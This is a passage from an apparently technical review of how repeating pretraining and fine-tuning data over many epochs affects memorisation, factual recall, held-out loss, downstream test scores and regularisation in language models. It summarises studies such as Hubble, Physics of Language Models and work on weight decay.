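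These two results suggest that extra copies of a passage raise the rate more than extra epochs do. If ten times as many copies multiply the rate by 1,000, then doubling the copies should multiply it by about eight, compared with three for doubling the epochs. One plausible reason is that another epoch also repeats all the text that competes with the passage.

Both studies are limited because heavily copied web text, such as licences and advertisements, is unusual. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Hubble* by choosing at random which texts to copy. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into this corpus between 0 and 256 times each. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not reduce the models' general ability.

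The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger corpus, so recall depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the corpus. The 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the smaller one. The final model did not retain texts inserted only during the first quarter of training, and it retained more when the texts were inserted only during the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. A model that can recite a passage halfway through training may therefore be unable to do so by the end.

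Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this forgetting in the Pythia models, a public family with saved checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they simulated a training update and calculated how much each part of it would change the loss on a memorised sequence. For sequences with more than five copies, updates from other text tended to undo the memorisation, so the model needed to see more copies to restore it. Other text interfered little with memorised sequences that had five copies or fewer, which may explain how a model can remember them from so few copies. The evidence comes from only 32 sequences of each kind.

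The exact-match test also gave inconsistent results. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as extractable from the same models, probably because of small numerical differences between the two set-ups.

### Memorising before held-out loss rises

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether memorisation begins only when overfitting does. The experiments used six model sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on WikiText-103, a corpus of 103 million tokens. The paper measured memorisation as the share of positions in the training text where the model's most probable next token was correct.

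Larger models needed fewer epochs to reach 90% on this measure, even at the same learning rate. They had also generally memorised a larger share of the corpus before the first epoch in which held-out perplexity rose. A falling held-out loss therefore does not show that a model has avoided memorising its training text. The models learned verbs and adjectives later than nouns, names and numbers, perhaps because the latter help to identify a particular passage.

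The measure is flawed because it also counts tokens that a model could have predicted without having seen the text. Larger models predict new text better, so some of their higher score before overfitting may come from general skill rather than memorisation. Eichin and colleagues also dispute the claim that larger models memorise faster. They did not find this in the Pythia models, which trained on a corpus thousands of times larger.

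Tirumala and colleagues also studied forgetting by inserting a batch of held-out text into training once, continuing with the normal corpus and tracking the model's accuracy on that batch. Accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level for larger models. Training on the batch several times before returning to the normal corpus raised this level by around one percentage point, while spreading the repeats out changed it by about 0.1 points. The loss could keep rising after accuracy had levelled off, because the model still ranked the correct token first but gave it a lower probability. Loss and accuracy are both common measures of memory, so whether a model appears to be still forgetting can depend on which one is used.

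A model can memorise nearly all of its training text and still improve on new problems, at least in fine-tuning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on worked solutions to reasoning problems, keeping the number of updates fixed. When a 7-billion-parameter model saw a smaller set 16 times instead of a larger set once, its next-token accuracy on the training text rose from 76% to 98%. Its accuracy on new problems also rose, from 17% to 39%, even though its loss on held-out solutions got worse. A 4-billion-parameter model improved with up to eight epochs but lost most of the gain with more. These models already knew the language and had only a particular way of reasoning to learn, so the result is weak evidence about pretraining.

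### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation in bits. A model that gives a text the probability p can compress it to −log₂ p bits, so a higher probability means a shorter code. They counted as memorised only the bits saved beyond what a reference model saves, since the reference represents general knowledge of the language. For real text, the reference was a model trained on much more data.

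To remove general knowledge, the team trained GPT-2-style models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. One string does not help to predict another, so any information a model stores about them must be memorised. The models memorised small sets of strings completely, but as the sets grew, the total stored in each model levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6.9 million parameters can hold about 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits.

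On real web text, held-out loss rose as the information in the corpus approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the corpus exceeded it. This is double descent with corpus size on the horizontal axis. The team suggests that a model without room to store each passage separately has to use patterns that many passages share, which also help it predict new text.

When a model's loss on new text is 2.0 nats, each token contains about 2.9 bits that the model cannot predict, so with a capacity of 3.6 bits, each parameter could hold about 1.2 tokens. At a loss of 4.0 nats, it could hold about 0.6. Both figures fall between the roughly five unique tokens per parameter in whole-corpus experiments where four epochs did little harm and the roughly half a token per parameter in those where dozens of epochs did serious harm.

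The match is suggestive, but capacity cannot explain every case of damage. By the same conversion, the subset that most harmed Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model would fill less than 2% of its capacity. The capacity experiments also ran far longer than pretraining does. In a million updates, a model saw a set of 100,000 strings about 20,000 times, so 3.6 bits is closer to what a model can eventually store than to what it stores in a few epochs.

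Morris and colleagues also compared recitation with the second kind of memory. They tried to identify training passages by their low loss, a method called membership inference, and measured success by the F1 score, which was 0.5 for random guessing. In some runs the score was 0.97 although the model could not recite a single passage. Hubble found the same pattern in a larger model, with 8 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training data. The model's loss on Wikipedia passages was detectably lower after four copies, but exact recitation became detectable only at 16.

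As the corpus grew, both signals faded. The models eventually completed training passages no more often than held-out ones, so the remaining correct completions came from general prediction. A fitted formula implies that with 100 or more tokens per parameter, the loss of an average passage no longer shows whether the model trained on it. The formula was only roughly accurate on larger models, where it predicted a score of 0.75 for two runs that scored 0.71 and 0.66. It also describes text without duplicates, so it may not hold for passages repeated hundreds of times.

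### Memorised text that cannot answer questions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the third ability using facts about fictional people. Web text would not work, since a model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have read the same question and answer in training. They generated 100,000 people, each with a unique name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. The biographies gave these six attributes in six sentences and averaged 73 tokens. The wording of each sentence came from a pool of about 50 templates.

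The basic corpus contained one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model on it from scratch for 540 passes. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had been trained on those people's biographies but not on questions about them, so it could answer correctly only if it had stored the facts in a form it could use outside the biographies.

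After pretraining, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning all its parameters, it answered questions about people in the fine-tuning set almost perfectly, but its answers about everyone else were almost always wrong. A model with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes over the data also failed to answer questions about people outside the fine-tuning set. So did models given lighter forms of fine-tuning, which change fewer parameters and so disturb the stored knowledge less.

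This is an extreme case of superficial memorisation. The model has a loss near zero on the training text and can recite it, but it cannot use the fact in any other setting. More passes do not help because there is almost no error left to correct.

The team then changed the biographies but kept the model and training settings the same. The table shows the share of correct answers about people outside the fine-tuning set.

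| Biographies for each person | Correct answers | Employer readable before any attribute appears |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% | 21% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% | 6% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% | 97% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% | almost 100% |

Even in the first row, the model correctly answered a third of the questions about birth dates, the only attribute that always came directly after the name. Shuffling each biography once did not help, because the model still saw a single version of it. With five versions of each biography, in different words and orders, the model answered nearly every question correctly.

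#### Where the model stores a fact

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's internal activity. They froze the pretrained model, except for a small adjustment to its embeddings, and trained probes at different points in the biography to predict each attribute. The last column of the table gives a probe's accuracy at predicting the employer when the model had seen the name but none of the attributes. Always guessing the most common employer would be right 1.5% of the time.

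When each person had one fixed biography, the probe could recover the employer only at the word just before it. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who studied this subject at this university works for Meta", which predicts the training text well. Birth date and birth city alone nearly always identify the person, because they have 13.4 million possible combinations and there are only 100,000 people. Training therefore doesn't push the model to attach the employer to the name.

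A question, however, gives only the person's name. When the order and wording of a biography change from one version to the next, the name is the only reliable clue that comes before every attribute, so the model attaches the facts to it. A second kind of probe, which was given the name alone, confirmed this. The more accurately this probe could read the attributes, the better the model answered questions after fine-tuning.

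Varied text about some people also improved accuracy on others. Adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each raised accuracy on the original people, whose biographies did not change, from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary English text did not have this effect. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even when each person's biography had only one wording.

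### What carries over to natural text

The Hubble models show a similar pattern in a corpus of ordinary web pages. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing personal detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if the prompt contained only the name. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases instead of exact copies, and at high copy counts the 8-billion-parameter one was better at answering from the name alone. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of invented biographies, also treats varied wording as necessary for real knowledge.

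The near-total failure is less likely in models trained on web text. The web describes famous people in many wordings and contains plenty of questions with answers, and either of these was enough to prevent the failure in the synthetic models. Allen-Zhu and Li's corpus was also small for the model, at about 0.06 tokens per parameter, and contained only biographies. The risk is greatest for a fact that appears in only one document, because more epochs repeat the same wording. Four epochs over that document resemble four identical biographies more than four different ones. Small specialist sources, which developers repeat most, probably contain many such facts. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important text before pretraining, which other researchers have tested on real corpora.

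Paraphrasing did not always help in Hubble, where a model trained on paraphrased test questions still failed on the originals. The team also inserted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, into the training data, then tested the model by having it fill in a blank. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, so repeating content in one format can harm performance on the same content in another.

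Superficial memorisation also makes training loss less informative. A model that links a person's employer to their birth date can have the same training loss as one that links it to their name, and the difference appears only when the models are asked questions. A fall in training loss during later epochs therefore does not guarantee that the model has learned anything it can use.

### Timing repeats by what the model has forgotten

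If repeated text is most useful once a model has begun to forget it, developers could use memory tests to decide when to repeat it. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues propose this in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) and call the useful interval between repeats the memorisation window. By memorisation they mean a lower loss on text the model has seen, whether or not it can recite the text.

One experiment trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb without repeats. At several checkpoints, it measured how much lower the model's loss was on text read a given number of tokens earlier than on unseen text. The gap was largest for text read about 150 million tokens earlier, and it mostly disappeared between 1 billion and 5 billion tokens. It followed the same curve at every checkpoint from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens. This suggests that a given model trained with a given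 recipe forgets the average text at the same rate throughout a run.

Under their rule, the model should not see a text again until the window has passed, and training should stop when scores on a separate test begin to fall. If a source is too small to fill the window, developers should mix in other text to space out the repeats. The team tried this with 800 million tokens of mathematics, adding FineWeb text to lengthen each epoch, and measured accuracy on 500 mathematics problems.

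| Tokens per epoch | Share of mathematics | Passes over the mathematics at peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 94% | about 30 |
| 0.95 billion | 84% | about 125 |
| 1.6 billion | 50% | about 175 |
| 3.2 billion | 25% | about 125 to 190 |

These peaks are far beyond four epochs, but the experiment does not show that spacing caused them. Adding 50 million tokens of web text to pure mathematics lengthened the interval between repetitions by only 6%, yet accuracy improved greatly. The variety of the added text must have mattered more than the delay in that case. The share of mathematics also fell as the epoch grew, which makes repetition less harmful. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this confounding and note that they tested only one subject at one model size.

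A second result has a similar problem. When the model was trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of web text, its held-out loss fell as quickly as it did with new text, and the team concluded that repeats regain their full value once the model has forgotten the text. But a corpus of that size gives this model 40 unique tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's rule for a fixed corpus, which does not take forgetting into account, predicts that about 30 epochs is best at that ratio.

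Chai and Xiong's runs that repeated each block of text consecutively give better evidence for spacing repeats. Those models had a much higher loss but almost no gap between seen and unseen text, so the gap is an unreliable guide to when to repeat text.

The proposed timing changes little for large corpora, because an ordinary epoch over hundreds of billions of tokens already separates repeats by far more than 5 billion tokens. Zuo and colleagues expect bigger models to forget more slowly, which could lengthen the window, but they have not measured it above 100 million parameters. They leave the adaptive scheduler for future work and do not compare timed repeats with ordinary reshuffling of the same text at equal compute.

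## Tests of downstream ability

Developers watch held-out loss because lower loss has usually come with better answers, summaries and code. This link can weaken after many epochs on the same text. A rising loss may mean that the model has lost ability, or only that it assigns probabilities badly but still chooses the right words.

### Where loss and ability agree

Muennighoff and colleagues tested the models from their fixed-compute experiment on 19 language tasks, such as science questions, story endings and summarisation. They ran each task with every number of worked examples from zero to five in the prompt, which gives 114 scores per model. They rescaled the scores to put guessing at 0 and perfect performance at 100, so 55% on a yes/no task becomes 10. The table shows average scores for the models trained on C4. The figures for the two smaller sizes are averages over five training runs.

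| Epochs | 2.8B parameters | 4.2B parameters | 8.7B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

Up to four epochs, the differences in score were no larger than the noise. By 44 epochs, all three models scored about 30% lower than the models trained on fresh text. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, followed the same pattern with less noise. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 24.7 after one epoch, 24.3 after four, 22.8 after 14 and 16.7 after 44.

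The 44-epoch models are also the ones whose held-out loss rose during training, so higher loss went with weaker ability here. But the team tested each model only at the end of its run, so the scores show that heavily repeated text produced worse models than fresh text, but not whether those models had been better halfway through.

Xue and colleagues' results have the same limit. The 1.9-point drop on SQuAD mentioned earlier was in F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one. F1 fell from 90.0 to 88.1 for a T5-Base model trained on 2²⁷ tokens repeated 256 times, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 82.4% to 79.9%.

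The gap was clearer on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where accuracy fell from 77.0% to 73.8%. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 68.9% to 66.4%. Repeated fine-tuning runs varied by a point or less, so noise doesn't explain these drops. But T5-Base never got worse at predicting masked tokens during pretraining, so the drops measure the accuracy lost by repeating text instead of training on new text.

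Following the same model through training is a better test of whether it loses ability. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued the pretraining of existing models on 100 million tokens of mathematics mixed with general text. With total compute fixed, accuracy on mathematics problems kept improving up to 30 passes over the mathematics data. In longer training, accuracy peaked at about 50 passes, then fell sharply as held-out loss rose.

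### Where they part

By contrast, in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving after held-out loss had reached its minimum and begun to rise. They trained an autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. The paper mainly compares autoregressive models with diffusion models, but this result concerns ordinary next-token training.

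A multiple-choice evaluation computes the model's loss on the text of each option and picks the option with the lowest loss, so only the ranking of the losses matters. Suppose the right option has a loss of 2.0 and a wrong one 2.5. If further epochs raise these to 3.0 and 4.0, the model is worse at predicting both texts but still picks the right one, and the gap has grown from 0.5 to 1.0. Ni and colleagues measured the losses on right and wrong options after their model began to overfit, and found that both rose while the average gap between them kept widening.

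Held-out loss also ranked the training corpora wrongly. Among models trained on low-, medium- and high-quality text, the one trained on medium-quality text had the lowest held-out loss, although better text led to higher scores on downstream tests.

The same thing can happen within a single passage. For example, a ten-token passage might have eight easy tokens and two hard ones, and the model might already give a wrong token a higher probability than the correct one at both hard positions.

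| | Fewer epochs | More epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token, eight easy positions | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the right token, two hard positions | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Mean loss | 0.87 | 1.42 |
| Right tokens if the model takes its top choice | 8 | 8 |
| Right tokens on average if it samples | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Chance that 16 samples include the right token at a hard position | 81% | 1.6% |

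The mean loss rises by almost two-thirds, but the model still gets the same eight tokens right. The loss on each of those eight falls from 0.51 to 0.05, so the whole increase comes from the two tokens that the model already got wrong, whose losses each rise from 2.30 to 6.91.

Results on multiple-choice tests and from greedy generation, where the model always picks its most probable token, do not change as long as the candidates keep the same ranking. Results from sampling, where the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, can change even then. In the example, a single sampled passage contains more correct tokens than before, but a system that samples many answers and keeps the best will almost never get past a hard position.

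Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also suffers. Suppose overfitting raises the model's confidence from 0.6 to 0.95 on all ten tokens, including the two it gets wrong at the hard positions. A system that sends any choice with confidence below 0.9 to a person would have flagged all ten tokens before overfitting, but would flag none afterwards.

### How long the protection lasts

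Greedy generation is less robust than the example suggests, because real training does change which token the model ranks first, and small changes add up over a long answer. If a solution needs 100 correct tokens and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets 37% of solutions right. At 98% per token, it gets 13% right. This assumes independent errors, but it shows how scores on a mathematics test can fall sharply while multiple-choice scores hardly change.

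Ni and colleagues suspect that overconfidence does little harm in generated text because it mostly affects tokens that don't matter to the task. The mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. They sorted held-out tokens by how confident the base model was about them. Loss on the half it was most confident about dropped to near zero and stayed there through heavy repetition, while loss on the quarter it was least confident about fell and then rose markedly, much as in the ten-token example. In a worked solution, these uncertain tokens are often the decisive steps rather than routine wording.

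Other generation tests suggest that ability falls some time after loss starts to rise. Ni and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code. Its held-out loss rose early, but its scores on programming tests typically did not fall until later.

*PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, describes a similar delay in fine-tuning. The developers fine-tuned their 8x22B model for five epochs, and held-out loss was lowest after the first and rose steadily afterwards. The output's overlap with reference texts peaked at the second epoch for single words and the third for word pairs, and both measures dropped steeply after that. Stopping at the lowest loss would have been too early, but continuing long after the loss began to rise would have been worse, so the team settled on two to three epochs.

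Developers who repeated pretraining data report conflicting results. The *PLLuM* team compared instruction-tuned models built from different pretraining epochs, and the one built on the first epoch's checkpoint did best. Zuo and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers reported gains from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text. Because corpus size, model size and tests were not all the same, the two reports don't establish how many epochs help.

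### Repeating long reasoning examples

The gap between loss and ability is largest in fine-tuning on worked solutions thousands of tokens long. Kopiczko and colleagues trained every run for 51,200 updates, with one example per update, and varied the number of distinct examples and epochs within that total. They chose each model's learning rate using the one-epoch run, so the tuning did not favour repetition. The table shows average accuracy in percent on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

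| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B did as well with 400 examples seen 128 times as with 3,200 seen 16 times, and more than twice as well as with 51,200 seen once. Its loss on held-out solutions rose throughout. Both Qwen models peaked and then got worse, the smaller one sooner, so the benefit of repetition is limited here too. Accuracy stopped improving roughly when a model could predict nearly every token of its training examples, and the team proposes this as a signal to stop training.

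#### What the repetition taught

Much of the gain came from learning to finish answers within the evaluation's limit of 30,000 tokens. The evaluation cut off longer answers and counted them as wrong. A breakdown of Olmo3-7B's 792 answers to GPQA questions separates this effect from the rest of the gain.

| Epochs | Answers finished | Correct answers | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
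| 1 | 31% | 105 | 43% |
| 4 | 62% | 223 | 46% |
| 16 | 99% | 317 | 41% |

Finished answers and correct answers both roughly tripled, while accuracy among finished answers hardly changed. The one-epoch model may have finished mainly the easier questions, in which case its 43% accuracy overstates its ability and the model trained on repeated data did reason better. Even so, the table doesn't show that repetition tripled the model's scientific ability.

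Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition draws out abilities the model already had from pretraining, though they regard the mechanism as an open problem. One of their experiments fits this explanation well. They trained Olmo3-7B on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, and after 16 epochs it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, against 37.3% for training on correct solutions. On GPQA the scores were 29.3% and 23.4%. Wrong solutions should have hurt a model that was learning mathematics from the examples, but not one that was learning how to lay out a long solution and when to stop.

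Repeating 200 examples also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, less than one pass over many examples did for the same number of updates.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned for 640 updates. Eight epochs on about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, and one epoch on about 20,000 gave 48.0%. Eight epochs on the larger set, with batches eight times as big, gave 66.0%. With the same small amount of compute, repeating fewer examples therefore worked better than training on more examples once, but the larger set still helped when it was repeated too.

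Ren and colleagues also tried to make the model overfit. Training for sixteen epochs with a falling learning rate did not lower scores on most tests. Keeping the rate constant lowered some scores outside mathematics late in training, and doubling the rate while keeping it constant lowered scores broadly, including in mathematics.

#### A cost that appears later

Repeating data during fine-tuning can cause damage that appears only after further training. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) trained two versions of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After one further epoch of training on everyday instructions, accuracy fell to 86.0% for the version trained on repeated solutions but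 stayed at 94.8% for the other.

A third version was trained on the same 579 problems just as often but with a new solution each time, and it lost no accuracy. The damage therefore came from repeating the same texts, not from training on few problems. Five updates of reasoning training restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Sheikh had trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model, and the damage appeared when later training continued on that adapter. Merging the adapter into the model and starting a new one prevented the drop in the same one-epoch stage. In a harsher test, the loss varied almost fivefold between runs, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

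#### Why this is not evidence about pretraining

These models had already been trained on trillions of tokens, or nearly that many, before they saw a repeated example. The 9-billion-parameter model solved 94.7% of its test problems before any fine-tuning if it was made to reason first. Fine-tuning had to change when and how it reasoned, which a few hundred demonstrations can teach. A model in pretraining has to learn its vocabulary, facts and skills from the corpus, and repeating a text does not add facts that the text lacks.

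The amounts of text differ just as much. The 3,200 examples contained at most 32 million tokens, under 0.005 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. Chai and Xiong's rule for pretraining gives less than one epoch at that ratio, but 16 epochs worked well. Held-out loss is also a weaker measure of ability here, because many different texts can be correct solutions to the same problem. A model that becomes confident in one way of solving a problem will predict a different solution badly but may still get the answer right.

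### Tests that are too small or too easy

Small differences in average scores can come from a single tiny task. One of the 19 tasks that Muennighoff and colleagues used, CB, has 56 questions. The 8.7-billion-parameter model scored 17.9 on it after four epochs and −22.8 after seven, and such swings move the average by up to two points. Without CB, the averages at one, three, four and seven epochs are 27.3, 26.5, 27.3 and 26.1, so most of the dip at three epochs and about half of the dip at seven disappear.

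The same task, CB, exaggerates the advantage of smaller models trained for longer. On 25 billion unique tokens, the 6.3-billion-parameter model scored 25.9 and the 8.7-billion-parameter model 23.5, but without CB the difference falls from 2.4 points to 0.9.

Other tasks were too hard to show a decline. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 3 or less on seven of the 19 tasks even when trained on fresh text, and a model that is already guessing can hardly score worse. The results of Ni and colleagues have the same problem on MMLU, where their autoregressive models reached only 29% and guessing gives 25%. Their evidence is much stronger on HellaSwag, where the models reached 41%. A test can also be too easy. If a model already passes it 95% of the time, an improvement or a small loss is hard to detect.

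There is good evidence that four epochs do no measurable harm to ability, to within about a point, in models with about five unique tokens per parameter. There is also good evidence that 44 epochs, at about half a unique token per parameter, produce a much weaker model than fresh text. A rising held-out loss alone is poor evidence of lost ability on multiple-choice tests, at least in models of around a billion parameters. There is less evidence on long generated answers, but it suggests a real decline after a delay. The pretraining studies provide little evidence on calibration, where, based on the ten-token example, damage should appear first.

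## Experiments with stronger regularisation and ensembles

Most epoch limits so far come from models trained with little or no regularisation. Teams that tuned regularisation for repeated text reached much lower losses and could train for more epochs, but this is only worthwhile when compute is far more plentiful than text.

### Why the methods suit repeated text

Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. In AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, each update subtracts the gradient step and η·λ·θ, where θ is the parameter, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. If the gradient step is zero, the update therefore multiplies the parameter by 1 − ηλ. Gradients reinforce a pattern found in many documents many times per epoch, but a detail found in one document only once.

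Kim and colleagues trained their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, for about 800 updates per epoch at a peak learning rate of 0.001. At that rate, the usual weight decay of 0.1 shrinks a parameter that gradient updates do not restore by about 8% between two passes over the data, and their tuned value of 3.2 shrinks it by about 92%. This estimate is rough because each parameter serves many patterns at once, but it suggests why the usual setting does little to erase memorised wording before the text is repeated.

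Dropout sets a random share p of the network's internal values to zero at each training step and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average the same. Each repetition of a passage then uses a different random part of the network, so the network can't rely on a few particular units to store it. Developers switch dropout off when they use the model.

Ensembling means training K models separately on the same text and averaging their logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the K probabilities for each token and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of 0.5 and a different wrong word 0.4. Each also gives 0.05 to the other model's wrong word and 0.05 to everything else. Their ensemble gives the right word a probability of 0.60. An ensemble's loss cannot exceed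 the average loss of its members, and the improvement is largest when they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues' solvable model suggests that such differences grow over many epochs.

### Tuning weight decay on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues took 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. In their standard recipe, they kept weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. Too many epochs or too many parameters raised the held-out loss. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, and the best loss at any size was 3.75.

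They then also tuned weight decay, separately for each size. Starting from a best guess, they doubled or halved either the number of epochs or the weight decay at each step, and stopped when no single change lowered the loss.

| Parameters | Best epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Best epochs with tuned weight decay | Tuned weight decay | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 8 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.003 |
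| 300M | 8 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.003 |
| 600M | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| 1.4B | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 |

The best weight decay for the two largest models was 32 times the usual value. With these settings, loss fell steadily with model size and closely followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The formula puts an infinitely large model at 3.43. It gives about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters, so the estimated limit lies only a little below what a real model reached. Repeating the fit with three random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02.

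Regression theory also predicts that loss stops rising with model size once regularisation is well tuned, but it has to be tuned at every size. When the team reused the weight decay of 0.8 that suited the smallest model, loss no longer fell steadily with size. When it reused that model's 16 epochs, the gains from larger models flattened much sooner. Strong weight decay also makes loss fall more slowly at first and then quickly near the end, as the learning rate declines, so anyone comparing settings halfway through a run would probably reject the best one.

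The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, had 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24. The researchers noticed this design flaw only after most of the experiments had finished. It may explain part of the largest model's poor result under the ordinary recipe.

### A second test on 100 to 400 million tokens

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search with a slightly different architecture and a dropout rate of 0.1. The table gives held-out losses for 100 million unique tokens of web text.

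| Parameters | One epoch | Weight decay 0.1, best number of epochs | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140M | 4.96 | 3.95 | 3.47 |
| 257M | 5.03 | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| 664M | 5.02 | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| 1.4B | 5.30 | not reported | 3.34 |

The best weight decay rose from 0.8 at 140 million parameters to 3.2 at 1.4 billion, much as in the first study. The gap between the last two columns overstates the effect of weight decay, because the runs with weight decay 0.1 kept the peak learning rate at 0.0002, while the tuned runs used rates 5 to 15 times as high. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate in both recipes, so their improvement of about 0.28, from 3.75 to roughly 3.47, is the more reliable estimate.

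Strong weight decay also worked on code, which had overfitted fastest in Chai and Xiong's experiments. Xu and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens of code with settings tuned only on web text, and loss fell with each increase in model size, from 1.064 at 72 million parameters to 0.983 at 1.4 billion. A poorly regularised baseline can also make rival methods look better than they are. At 257 million parameters, a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in randomly masked tokens, reached a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the autoregressive model when both used a weight decay of 0.1. With strong weight decay for both, the autoregressive model had a slightly lower loss, at 3.42 against 3.48.

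The Chinchilla law describes these well-regularised models badly. Because its terms for parameters and data are separate, it implies the same loss gap between a 100-million-token corpus and a 400-million-token one for every model, but the measured gap grew with model size. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a formula, SoftQ, in which whichever resource is scarcer limits the loss:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

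The constant ρ sets how sharply the limiting factor changes from parameters to data. The formula omits the number of epochs because it predicts the loss after a full search for the best training settings. When fitted to corpora of up to 300 million tokens, it predicted the loss at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form. It also fitted the other team's runs best.

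That is a good result for 15 data points and five constants, but SoftQ is unlikely to hold on much larger corpora. It predicts that a loss of 0.306 would remain with unlimited text and parameters, while the laws that Kim and colleagues fitted to corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens predict about 1.9.

### What strong weight decay costs

Strong weight decay makes a model worse when the text is new, because it suppresses rare patterns even when they are useful. Lovelace and colleagues measured its effects on overfitting and on single-epoch loss by repeating their FineWeb sweep at four settings of weight decay and fitting their additive-penalty law to each. P is the overfitting coefficient in that law, and E is the loss floor from the single-epoch runs.

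| Weight decay | P | E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient by about 70%. The next table applies the one-parameter version of the law, with the fitted constants, to a model of 250 million parameters trained on 250 million unique tokens.

| Epochs | Predicted loss, weight decay 0.1 | Predicted loss, weight decay 1.0 |
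|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.29 |
| 8 | 3.18 | 3.17 |
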